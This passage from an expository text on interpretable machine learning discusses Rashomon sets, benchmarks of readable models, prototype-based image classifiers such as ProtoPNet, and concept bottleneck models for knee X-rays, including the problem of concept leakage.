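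The fourth step makes a comparison only with the best model in the simpler class. The evidence that simple models can match complex ones comes from the third step, which depends on how much data the analyst has. With data on a hundred times as many people, luck matters much less and a deeper tree may be worth using again. Noise limits how much complexity a given dataset can support, but it doesn't show that the process behind the data is simple.

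Semenova, Rudin and Parr examine when a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model. They begin with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a random sample of 526 will include at least one good model more than 99% of the time. But real simple models are not a random sample of complex ones. The smaller class in this example is also "simpler" only because it contains fewer models, and a neural network is no easier to read when it belongs to a class of 526 than to a class of 100,000.

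Their main theorem relies on distance instead of chance. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. It also assumes that the errors of two models δ apart differ by at most K × δ, for some constant K. If K is 2, δ is 0.005 and the best complex model has an error of 0.32, the simple model nearest to it has an error of at most 0.32 + 0.01 = 0.33, which puts it in the Rashomon set. A larger Rashomon set has room for more neighbourhoods of radius δ, each with its own simple model.

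This argument depends mostly on the assumption that simple models lie close to good complex ones. If they do, a simple model will be accurate even if there are few other good models. Otherwise, even a very large Rashomon set might contain only complicated models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. They suggest running several different algorithms on the data, because a large Rashomon set is more likely if the results are similar. A lender who finds that five black boxes perform alike therefore has a good reason to look for a readable model, though there may not be one.

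Even when a simple, accurate model exists, it can be hard to find. In the worst case, finding the best sparse model is among the hardest kinds of computing problem. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the points, before an algorithm helped him do it.

Rudin regards the choice among many good models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one they find most readable without losing accuracy. The choice can also be a burden, as it might be for the 24-year-old defendant whose prediction changes from one optimal rule list to another.

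### Rearrests, chairs and X-rays

Rudin uses noise to explain why simple models do well on some problems and badly on others. Rearrest is noisy because some people with identical records are rearrested and others aren't, so even a complicated model will make mistakes. Recognizing objects in photographs involves little noise, because the picture itself shows whether it contains a chair, so added complexity can keep improving a model until it makes almost no mistakes. She argues that this is why neural networks dominate work on images and language but have made little difference to predictions of rearrest or illness.

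Noise is probably only part of the explanation. The columns in a risk table also have clear meanings, unlike the pixels in a photograph. Randomly mislabelling 30% of a large collection of photographs would make the problem noisy, but a short formula that used a few pixels would still be useless, and a neural network could probably still learn to recognise chairs. Rudin's 2018 article put more weight on meaningful columns than on noise, and those columns are needed to explain why a short formula works on a risk table.

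Language also doesn't fit her division well. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and this outcome is noisy because the same opening words can continue in many ways. Yet very large networks are far better at this task than simple models. They have an enormous amount of text to learn from, and the next word depends on the earlier ones in complicated ways.

Tables and images can each have either noisy or near-certain outcomes. A table might list the positions of the pieces in a chess endgame, with the winner under perfect play as the outcome. Its columns would be meaningful and its data free of noise, but there is no reason to expect a short rule to predict the winner. Medical images can have noisy outcomes, because two radiologists may disagree about the same X-ray, and two patients whose X-rays show the same damage may fare differently. A simple formula applied to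 the pixels would still fail, so a readable model would first need some way to turn the image into named findings.

There can also be many good models without a simple one among them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes large neural networks that perform equally well but have different internal mechanisms. Explanations of two networks with almost the same accuracy can even contradict each other, with the same input counting for a prediction in one and against it in the other. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of either network would describe only one of many possible ways to make the prediction. Rudin allows that the Rashomon effect may be weaker where outcomes are near-certain, but the more important difference may be that no simple model performs nearly as well as these networks.

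A simple model is not necessarily understandable. Semenova, Rudin and Parr measure simplicity mathematically, for example by the degree of a polynomial or the number of non-zero weights. By these measures a short formula is simple, even if its variables are too heavily processed for it to be decomposable. The New York engineers could criticize their model usefully because its variables described things they worked with, such as cables and past incidents, not because of how many terms it had.

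### The cost in accuracy

Published comparisons can exaggerate the difference between methods. Rudin complains that journals and conferences often reject papers that report little improvement, which encourages researchers to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Researchers who propose readable models have the same incentive. Large comparisons by people with no new method to promote are therefore especially useful.

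In January 2026, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues published a benchmark of this kind, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which tested readable methods on 216 real datasets. The task was to predict a quantity in 137 of them and a yes-or-no outcome in the other 79. They compared nine methods on the first task and seven on the second, with some methods in both groups, and limited settings such as tree depth to keep the models readable.

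The explainable boosting machine, an additive model of the kind that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, was the most accurate method overall. Its lead was slight on yes-or-no outcomes, where most of the other methods performed too similarly for a stable ranking. The methods differed much more in predicting quantities. Additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation, did well, while plain linear models were near the bottom. These results support Rudin's point that Breiman's idea of simplicity was too narrow.

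An algorithm that searches for the best sparse tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method, with slightly lower accuracy, but took roughly 100 times as long to train. Billa and colleagues call this an "interpretability tax". The longer training time would hardly matter for a credit model that a bank updates once a year, but it could rule out the method for a system that needs a new model every few hours.

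The benchmark offers only weak evidence about noise. For tasks that involved predicting a quantity, Billa and colleagues used the error of a simple nearest-neighbour prediction as a sign of noisy or irregular data. Every method was less accurate when this error was higher, but their ranking mostly stayed the same. If noise favours simple models, one might expect the simplest methods to rise in the ranking. However, the measure can't separate noise from a complicated pattern, and all the methods tested were readable.

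The benchmark included no black boxes, so it can't show how much less accurate readable models are. The cases so far provide better estimates. Readable models matched the black boxes on the Broward County, pneumonia and FICO data, and the gap in New York was at most 1%. Selbæk and Hammer found an average gap of 0.017 in AUC. On tables with meaningful columns, then, the AUC of a well-made readable model usually seems to be at most about 0.02 lower than a black box's. The gap may be larger for particular datasets, especially where the outcome depends on unusual combinations of facts.

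Tabular foundation models could change this estimate. TabPFN, the best known, is a neural network trained on a very large number of artificial tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without the usual fitting. Its developers have reported higher accuracy than boosted trees on small and medium-sized tables. The pneumonia, FICO and New York comparisons are all older than TabPFN, so they didn't test it against a readable model. An average lead over boosted trees wouldn't show that TabPFN beats readable models on data like these, because the lead could come mainly from tables with little noise. A fairer test would compare TabPFN with a carefully built additive model on records of rearrest, illness or default, with equal effort spent on each.

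## Identifying birds: classifiers that compare image parts with examples

The rule list, the pneumonia model and the credit scorecard all start from facts that mean something to the people who use them. A photograph supplies only pixel values. A sparse model for such data might predict a cardinal whenever the red value in row 80, column 112 is above 200. Anyone could apply this rule, and it is shorter than the three-rule list for rearrest, but it would predict badly because that pixel may fall on the bird's breast in one photograph and on a berry in the next. Even when the rule was right, nobody would learn anything about the bird from it. Sparsity helps with tables because it leaves people fewer meaningful facts to keep in mind. Single pixels aren't meaningful facts, which is why Rudin writes that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense".

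### A definition borrowed from experts

Rudin accepts that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability and that different uses of images may need different ones. Her group based its definition on how experts explain their judgements about images to other people. An ornithologist who identifies a clay-coloured sparrow will point to its head and wing bars and say they look like those of a typical one. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), a neural network that classifies birds by the same kind of comparison. Each of its prototypes is a stored part of a training photograph, such as one sparrow's head.

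Chen and colleagues wanted a form of interpretability that matches how people "describe their own thinking". People can be wrong about their own thinking, as Lipton's example of college admissions shows, and an ornithologist may recognise a bird at a glance and find the reasons afterwards. ProtoPNet is supposed to avoid this problem because its predictions depend on the comparisons used to explain them.

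### From photograph to prediction

ProtoPNet first passes the photograph through a conventional image network, which turns it into a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell corresponds to a patch of the photograph and holds 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. These numbers, called features, may reflect colour, shape or texture, but none has a name.

The model also stores ten prototypes for each of 200 species, or 2,000 in total, and each prototype is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet compares every prototype with all 49 cells, using the score

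similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε)).

Here d is the squared distance between the two lists (the sum of the squared differences between their numbers), and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the lists are identical. If ε is near zero, a d of 0.1 gives a score of log(1.1 / 0.1), or about 2.4, and a d of 2 gives log(3 / 2), or about 0.4. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, so a matching patch counts equally wherever it lies in the photograph.

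The model then multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results for each species. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against a prototype of its wing. If both weights were 1, these two matches would add 10.9 points to the woodpecker's total. The other prototypes also contribute points, and the model predicts the species with the highest total. The explanation shows each matching patch of the photograph next to its prototype and lists the points for each match, much like a credit scorecard.

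The training photographs are labelled only by species, with no labels for parts such as heads or wings, so the model has to learn which parts are useful. Training has three stages. The first adjusts the features and prototypes together to reduce classification errors. It also penalises photographs that have no patch close to a prototype of their own species, and patches that are close to a prototype of another species.

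After this stage, a prototype is only a list of numbers that may not correspond to any picture. The next stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the list for the nearest patch in the training photographs of its species, so people can look at that patch. The last stage readjusts the weights and pushes those that connect a prototype to other species towards zero. This sparsity lets an explanation consist mainly of resemblances to one species and leave out differences from the other 199.

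Projection could change the model's predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that it can't reverse a correct one if the prototypes move only slightly and the leading species is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per species, the lead must be at least about 14 points, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on a standard collection of bird photographs, cropped to the bird. They built versions of it on six existing networks and compared each with the same network without prototypes:

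| Underlying network | Accuracy with prototypes | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Adding prototypes raised the accuracy of the two VGG networks and lowered that of the other four, by up to 3.5 percentage points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets brought accuracy to 84.8%, close to that of the best image networks of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes to 30 per species. On uncropped photographs, three combined ProtoPNets reached 80.8%, while the best competing model that Chen and colleagues list reached 86.5%.

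Rudin and colleagues cite ProtoPNet among methods that "do not sacrifice accuracy", which is a generous reading of these results. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising, because photo labels have little of the noise that helps simpler models match complex ones.

### Similar to the model, similar to people

The explanation "this looks like that" works only if patches the model scores as similar also look similar to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that such patches can look different. In one test, they altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice. ProtoPNet still predicted the right species, but a prototype of a bird's head now matched a patch on the photographed bird's stomach.

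In their other test, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves traces that people can barely see. They compressed the training photographs of half the species, as might happen if a collection came from several sources. For those species, the trained models gave high similarity scores to compressed test photographs and much lower scores to the same photographs without compression. Accuracy also fell, which suggests that the models were using the traces to recognise species. The explanations did not show this, because they only paired parts of one bird with similar parts of another.

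The compression test is the more worrying of the two because a wing matched to a wing looks right even when the score depends on compression, whereas anyone can see that a head matched to a stomach is wrong. A doctor could find the asthma error in the pneumonia model because asthma had its own labelled term. ProtoPNet has no such term for compression, whose effect is spread across unnamed features.

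Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They also found that training on altered photographs made the models more robust but somewhat less accurate.

### Asking people about prototypes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation on nearly 1,000 people recruited online. One came from ProtoPNet and another from ProtoTree, a related model that arranges prototypes in a decision tree. At each branch, ProtoTree checks whether the photograph contains a patch similar to a prototype. Participants saw the predictions and explanations without species names, so that they couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

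With ProtoTree, participants correctly judged whether a prediction was right 53.6% of the time. In another version of the study, which asked them to pick the first step in the tree they disagreed with, the figure was 52.8%. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. The tree format was probably not the obstacle, because participants scored 86.5% on questions about a simple decision tree.

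ProtoPNet's explanations made people too trusting. Participants believed 73.2% of its correct predictions, but also 53.6% of its wrong ones. They did better at choosing the right prediction from four, each shown with its explanation, and succeeded 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. However, this test used only photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly.

These tasks measure whether an explanation helps people catch mistakes, not whether they understand the model. A judge can follow every step of the three-rule list for rearrest without knowing which third of its predictions will be wrong. Another HIVE measurement bears more directly on interpretability. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the patch it matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between participants' ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship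 and 1 a perfect one. They found no statistically significant relationship for ProtoPNet either.

Participants still wanted explanations. For low-risk uses such as identifying birds, they said on average that they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate. For high-risk uses such as driving, the average was 10.9 points. ProtoPNet is less accurate than its underlying networks, but the gap is smaller than either figure. By this standard its explanations are worth the lost accuracy, even though they gave people limited help in spotting errors.

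Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised the design of HIVE. It covered only two prototype models and one set of photographs, asked for fine-grained ratings that people may interpret differently, and hid the models' scores from participants. They ran their own experiments with six prototype models, on photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs and their wild relatives. They divided interpretability into three questions:

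| Question | ProtoPNet | Best prototype model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the prototype show a relevant part of the object? | 65.5% | 95.2% (TesNet) |
| Do the prototype and the matched patch show the same thing? | 40.4% | 43.0% (TesNet) |
| Can people predict the model's answer from its explanation? | 96.0% | 96.0% (ProtoPNet) |

The first two rows give the share of prototypes or matches that people accepted, and the third gives the share of the model's answers they predicted correctly. For the third question, participants saw the ten strongest prototypes with their relative scores and a code number for each species. Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's answer. Participants could therefore do well without looking at the bird, by noticing which code number appeared most often with high scores. The 96% shows that the final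 sum is easy to follow, but it doesn't measure whether the matches make sense. The sum can be hard to follow in other designs. For ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between species, people predicted only 48.8% of answers.

Davoodi and colleagues attribute the poor matches to training, which rewards a classifier for telling species apart, whether or not it finds a close resemblance. Suppose the nearest patch in a photograph has a squared distance of 2 from a sparrow prototype and 5 from a jay prototype. The scores are about 0.41 and 0.18, so the model correctly predicts a sparrow even though the patch is close to neither prototype. In one of their trials, TesNet was right about 88% of the time with a single prototype for each of seven kinds of animal, yet the prototypes looked very different from the patches they matched.

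### Partly interpretable

Given the 2,000 similarity scores and the weights, a patient person could check the totals in ProtoPNet's last step. But nobody could work out by hand why the learned similarity measure gave a patch a score of 6.499. In Lipton's terms, the model is not simulatable, and it is decomposable only if each prototype represents what its picture suggests.

Rudin and colleagues partly concede this. They distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation people can understand, from partially interpretable ones, and generally prefer fully interpretable models for tabular data. For images, they accept that a person may be unable to follow the step from pixels to features, but argue that the person can check the result by eye. Such a check would catch the head matched to a stomach, but in the compressed photographs the match looks right even though the explanation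 omits something that affected the prediction.

Rudin holds that ProtoPNet is inherently interpretable because its explanations "are the actual computations of the model". This is true of the scores and weights, but the explanation also shows people two pictures, when the model is comparing lists of numbers. Reading a high score as "this wing looks like that wing" is an interpretation that can be wrong, so ProtoPNet is better described as partly interpretable.

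The outlined location can also be wrong. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, describes a test that alters a photograph's background and measures whether the prototypes' scores change. If they do, the model depends on more than the part of the bird the explanation marks. The survey concludes that prototype models "are not intrinsically interpretable in practice", because they learn their prototypes without guidance about what the parts should mean to people.

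To find out what a prototype responds to, researchers can change a single property of a photograph, such as its colour, and see whether the score drops. Elhadri and colleagues recommend this because it tests the model itself. A language model's description of the prototype, by contrast, covers only what the language model can detect in the picture. But altering inputs and watching the outputs is a post-hoc method, and Rudin argued for prototypes on the grounds that they would make such methods unnecessary.

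### Editing the prototypes

Rudin's group has also given a practical reply, which is that people can see a bad prototype and remove it. Simply deleting one may unbalance the model, and retraining can take days. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, found a faster way, called Proto-RSet. They keep the features and prototypes fixed and find the Rashomon set for the final weights alone. Near the best weights, w\*, the error that training minimises is approximately

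L(w) ≈ L(w\*) + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*),

where H records how fast the error rises as the weights move away from w\* in each direction. The weights that keep L(w) below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around w\*. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which amounts to cutting a flat slice through the ellipsoid. Any point on the slice is a good model that does without the prototype. If the slice misses the ellipsoid, no such model exists in the set, and the software warns the user.

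To test the method, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 species, using a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet that relied on the squares. They then asked 31 people without special training to remove every prototype that focused on a square. On average, participants removed 81 prototypes in about 34 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computation. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 6.4 when the same prototypes were deleted without adjusting the other weights.

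They also applied it to a model that classifies skin lesions. Ten of its 21 prototypes either responded to something other than the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet flagged the tenth as unsafe to remove, and when Donnelly and colleagues removed it anyway, accuracy dropped to 57.9%. The model evidently depended on a prototype that seemed irrelevant to people. This would probably have been harder to discover with an ordinary black box.

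These experiments show that people can correct flaws they can see, such as the coloured squares, but compression traces are harder to notice. Also, because every model in the set uses the same features, choosing a different model changes how much weight each match gets but not which patches are treated as similar.

### Newer prototype models

Much recent work tries to make the prototypes clearer. PIP-Net (2023), a successor to ProtoPNet, trains its features so that each prototype responds to the same kind of part in different photographs. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) compared three models and judged PIP-Net the most interpretable, whereas ProtoPNet had mostly learned low-level image characteristics instead of object parts. But *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often come across PIP-Net prototypes that mix several visual concepts, and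 proposes a way to split them. Another model, LucidPPN, separates colour from shape and texture, so its explanations can show which of these made two patches similar.

Other researchers have shortened the explanations. In *ProtoSolo*, Peng, He and Chen (2025) classify each photograph using a single active prototype and report accuracy similar to that of other leading interpretable models. One comparison is easier to understand than ten, but the explanation then depends more on that one match looking right. Davoodi and colleagues found that models with very few prototypes can match a prototype to patches that look quite different from it.

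*EPIC* (2025) adds prototypes to a network that has already been trained. *OPAL* (2026) points out that this leaves the network's original predictions unchanged, and contrasts this approach with models that are interpretable by design. But the two kinds of explanation can look much the same to users, so they can't tell from a display of matching bird parts whether the model is interpretable by design.

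Some of the newest models try to narrow the gap between the two kinds of similarity. The prototypes that *Engram Memory Network* (2026) retrieves are on average 17% closer in appearance to the new image than those of the best earlier model. This figure comes from automatic measures of visual similarity, because a study with people was not feasible.

*DisParQ* (2026) provides better evidence. Its human study had three versions with 40 participants each. Participants saw a prototype and a new image with four marked regions, and had to pick the region that the model matched to the prototype. The odds of a correct answer with DisParQ were 1.5 times as high as with PIP-Net and 2.1 times as high as with another model, CFM. For example, if people were right 60% of the time with PIP-Net, odds 1.5 times as high would mean about 69%. Unlike the task in which people could count code numbers, this one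 requires them to predict which regions the model treats as similar. But they could still pick the correct wing without knowing whether the model matched it by its shape or by some trace people can't see.

How much this matters depends on who uses the model. A birdwatcher can treat the matched wing as a hint, look at the bird again and consult a field guide. A doctor may have no such independent check, and medical images contain misleading clues of both kinds. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net for skin lesions that had learned to recognise coloured patches found only in photographs of benign lesions. A dermatologist who saw that prototype would know something was wrong. If the clue had been noise from one clinic's camera, the prototype might have shown an ordinary piece of skin.

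## Grading knee X-rays: classifiers that pass through named findings

A prototype gives a doctor a picture to compare with her patient's, but no name for what the two have in common. Radiologists usually explain a judgement by naming what they see, such as bone spurs or a narrowed space between the bones when they grade knee arthritis. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that first predict the findings a radiologist would name, then compute the grade from those predictions alone.

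### Findings first, then the grade

The model has the form

predicted grade = f(g(x)),

where x is the X-ray. The first stage, g, is an image network that turns the X-ray into ten scores, one for each finding. The second stage, f, is a much smaller network that turns the ten scores into a grade from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues call the findings concepts. The ten scores are the bottleneck, because f receives no other information about the X-ray.

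They used 36,369 knee X-rays for which radiologists had recorded both the findings and the grade, and they trained the two stages in three ways:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the recorded findings, and f separately learns to predict the grade from the recorded findings.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so it can adjust to g's usual mistakes.
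- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the error in the grade + λ × the error in the findings. A small λ lets the scores drift away from the radiologists' findings if that improves the grade.

They did the same for bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. These were the results in 2020:

| Model | Knees: typical error, in grades | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
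| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Image networks have improved since then, so the figures are largely dated. But all the models for each task used the same underlying network, so the comparison still shows how the bottleneck affected performance. It did not worsen predictions on the knees, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The sequential knee model also needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match the ordinary network, though radiologists had to supply ten extra labels for each X-ray.

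### Correcting a finding

A doctor who disagrees with one of the scores can change it and have the model recompute the grade. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the second stage is the formula

grade = 0.2 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × bone spur,

with each finding scored from 0 to 3. The first stage gives an X-ray 1 for narrowing and 2 for bone spur, so the predicted grade is 1.8. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0. The grade falls to 0.8. With an ordinary network, she could only reject the grade and substitute her own.

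Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with the radiologists' recorded values. Correcting two findings lowered the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Using the same X-rays, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that the error was 0.16 when all ten findings came from the radiologists. Most of the model's error therefore came from misreading the X-ray, which a radiologist can correct.

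However, no radiologist took part in these simulations. They assume that the doctor always supplies the recorded value, which for most findings came from a single reader. A doctor who has checked all ten findings has done most of the grading herself, so the method saves work only if she can quickly tell which scores need attention.

### The user's own words

This design is based on the idea that an interpretable model makes its predictions using the terms of the people who use it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict version of this definition, requiring that the output can be "deterministically and uniquely traced" to how strongly each meaningful concept is present.

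Neither version requires the model to be short. The real second stage for the knees has about 3,000 parameters, too many to work through by hand. But by changing one number, a radiologist can still find out exactly what the model would have predicted without the bone spur, and so whether it would still have predicted severe arthritis. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the one for a refused loan. For an ordinary image network, such an explanation could only describe changes to pixels.

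For the birds, the second stage is a weighted sum that anyone can read. Koh and colleagues also tried a weighted sum for the knees. It was easier to read than the small network and graded about as accurately, but it was less useful to a doctor who wanted to correct its findings, because the corrections helped less. The researchers could not explain why.

The first stage remains a black box in every version, because nobody can follow the calculation that turns an X-ray into a 2 for bone spur. The reason to believe the "bone spur" label is that the scores usually agree with radiologists on X-rays the network hasn't seen. But a score can agree with a radiologist's finding and still contain other information.

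### Leakage

Suppose the first stage gives a score of 2.0 to a knee with a moderate bone spur and 2.3 to a knee with the same spur and a cyst. A doctor would read both scores as "moderate spur", but the second stage could learn that the extra 0.3 means a worse knee. Researchers call this leakage. If the doctor corrects the 2.3 to 2.0, she unknowingly deletes the information about the cyst.

Margeloiu and colleagues found evidence of leakage by training knee models with only one finding each. If a model's score measured only that finding, the model should predict the grade no better than the radiologists' own value for the finding does. Predictions from the radiologists' values had typical errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the finding. The one-finding models, when jointly trained, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as with all ten findings. Their single score evidently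 contained much of the network's information about the grade.

Joint training encourages leakage, because the first stage is rewarded for anything that improves the grade. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can also occur without joint training. They trained a first stage on handwritten digits to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and only afterwards trained a second stage to tell odd digits from even ones using those scores. The images included no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were always absent and the second stage should have been right 50% of the time. It was right 69% of the time, because the scores varied slightly with the shapes of the digits.

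Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated quantities were positive, but Mahinpei and colleagues included only two of them in the model's concept list. When exactly one of those two is positive, the answer depends on the third, so a model limited to whether each listed quantity was positive would have an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its scores for the two listed concepts also encoded whether the third quantity was positive.

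Parisini and colleagues turn this into a measurement. They use mutual information, I(a; b), which is the amount that knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. If c is the true finding, ĉ the model's score for it and y the grade, the score leaks when

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y),

that is, when the score reveals more about the grade than the finding itself does. A score can also leak information about other findings. These measures predicted how well different models responded to corrections. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a related test, which checks whether the concepts least related to the answer predict it better from the model's scores than from the true labels.

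In practice, correcting a model's concept scores may do harm. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the knee X-rays, replacing the model's scores with the true findings slightly increased the error. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. If a clinician then corrected that score, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

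Proposed remedies work only in part. One is to train the stages independently and reduce each score to yes or no. Parisini and colleagues hold that such a model cannot leak. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could encode a good deal of information about the images. They also tested concept whitening, a method by Rudin and two colleagues that makes the concepts' scores uncorrelated, and could still predict each concept from the parts of the network assigned to the others.

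### Scoring clarity

Many newer models use CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to rate how well each concept's name fits an image, so nobody has to label the concepts by hand. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) compared such models with models trained on human concept labels, using 312 bird attributes as the concepts. CLIP's ratings were hardly better than chance at identifying the attributes, with an AUC of 0.57. Yet one model built on these ratings identified the right species in 83% of the photographs, more than any of the models trained on human labels.

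Panousis and Marcos therefore propose a measure, Clarity, that combines three quantities: accuracy (A), sparsity (S, the share of concepts the model leaves unused for a given image) and concept precision (P, the share of the concepts it does use that are really present). Clarity is their harmonic mean,

Clarity = 3 / (1/A + 1/S + 1/P),

which stays low if any of the three is low. The table compares the clearest and the most accurate of their own models on the birds:

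| Model | Accuracy | Attributes used per photograph | Share of those present | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest (human labels) | 77.5% | about 11 | 54% | 0.72 |
| Most accurate (CLIP ratings) | 83.2% | about 51 | 15% | 0.33 |

An ordinary average would give the second model 0.61 and hide that most of the attributes it uses are absent from the bird. The pattern was the same on photographs of scenes, where the most accurate model scored 0.23 and the clearest scored 0.51.

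In a study, 50 people saw only the attributes a model had used and judged whether its prediction was right. Their average trust in a model correlated with its Clarity at 0.97 and with precision alone at 0.94, so the other two parts of the measure may add little. Trust was not significantly related to accuracy, and if anything fell as accuracy rose. Clarity therefore tracks how convincing people find an explanation, and an explanation can convince them even when the prediction is wrong.

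The measure has other limits. It requires human labels for the concepts in each image, which many of the newer models are meant to work without. Because it includes accuracy, even a fully readable model would score lower if it predicted a noisy outcome such as rearrest. Precision depends only on whether a concept is present, so a score of 2.3 for a real bone spur would count as correct even if the 0.3 represented a cyst.

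### Concepts without human labels

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, take concepts from the image side of CLIP instead. CLIP turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and they average the embeddings of all the cat photographs to get one for "cat". The embedding for a broader category, such as "mammal", is the average of the categories directly below it. A concept is the difference between a category and the one above it. For example, subtracting "bear" from "polar bear" should leave whatever distinguishes polar bears, such as white fur. The embedding for a cat is then a sum of such steps:

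cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal).

To explain a new photograph, the method starts at the top of the hierarchy and works down, choosing the steps that best account for the photograph's embedding. It keeps several candidate paths so that one early mistake doesn't determine the result. A simple classifier then predicts the category from the chosen steps. On three collections of photographs, the method recovered the correct concepts more often than other interpretable methods. Its accuracy was competitive, and it was the most accurate of the interpretable methods when there were few examples of each category.

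Nobody has to label the concepts in each photograph. For two of the collections, the names come from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and for the third, they come from a hierarchy generated by software. A path counts as "correct" if it leads to the photograph's true category, whether or not anyone checked for white fur. If most polar bears in the photographs stand on snow, the learned difference between "polar bear" and "bear" will include snow. A path from animal to mammal to cat also identifies the object without giving the evidence, so a radiologist would learn little from a path like "joint disease, arthritis, severe arthritis".

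### Who chooses the words

People chose which findings the knee model would use. In the medical study that supplied the X-rays, radiologists assessed 18 findings. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of them, including cysts and calcium deposits, because they were absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. The network could not learn to predict these findings, and including them made the grades less accurate. These are sensible engineering reasons, but a doctor whose patient has a cyst can't tell the model about it.

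The study also lacked data on most findings for people who never showed clear arthritis, so Koh and colleagues recorded those findings as absent. The two lowest grades then couldn't be told apart by their findings, so the researchers merged those grades. For the birds, online workers who weren't experts provided the labels, and they disagreed about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues settled such disputes by majority vote and gave every bird of a species the same attributes.

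Even a well-chosen vocabulary suits only some users. A radiologist can use "sclerosis of the medial tibia" as a reason for a grade, but the patient would need someone to explain it.

The harder problem is that the named concepts may not capture all the useful information. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and that a model limited to them will often be too inaccurate to be useful. He trained two bird classifiers. The one limited to 22 named attributes was right 47.6% of the time, while the one that could also use 500 unnamed numbers was right 73.3% of the time. Both predicted the named attributes about equally well. The second also responded well to corrections, because its training penalised mistakes that remained after the named attributes were set to their true values.

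He then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as when he trained the first model twice from different random starting points. He concludes that it is unclear in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable, and that a partial explanation is still useful. A partial explanation can be useful, but comparing the largest weights doesn't settle whether the leaky model is less interpretable. Hundreds of smaller weights can add up to more than the largest five, and the extra 26 points of accuracy presumably come from the unnamed numbers. The leaky model is not interpretable by Parisini and colleagues' definition.

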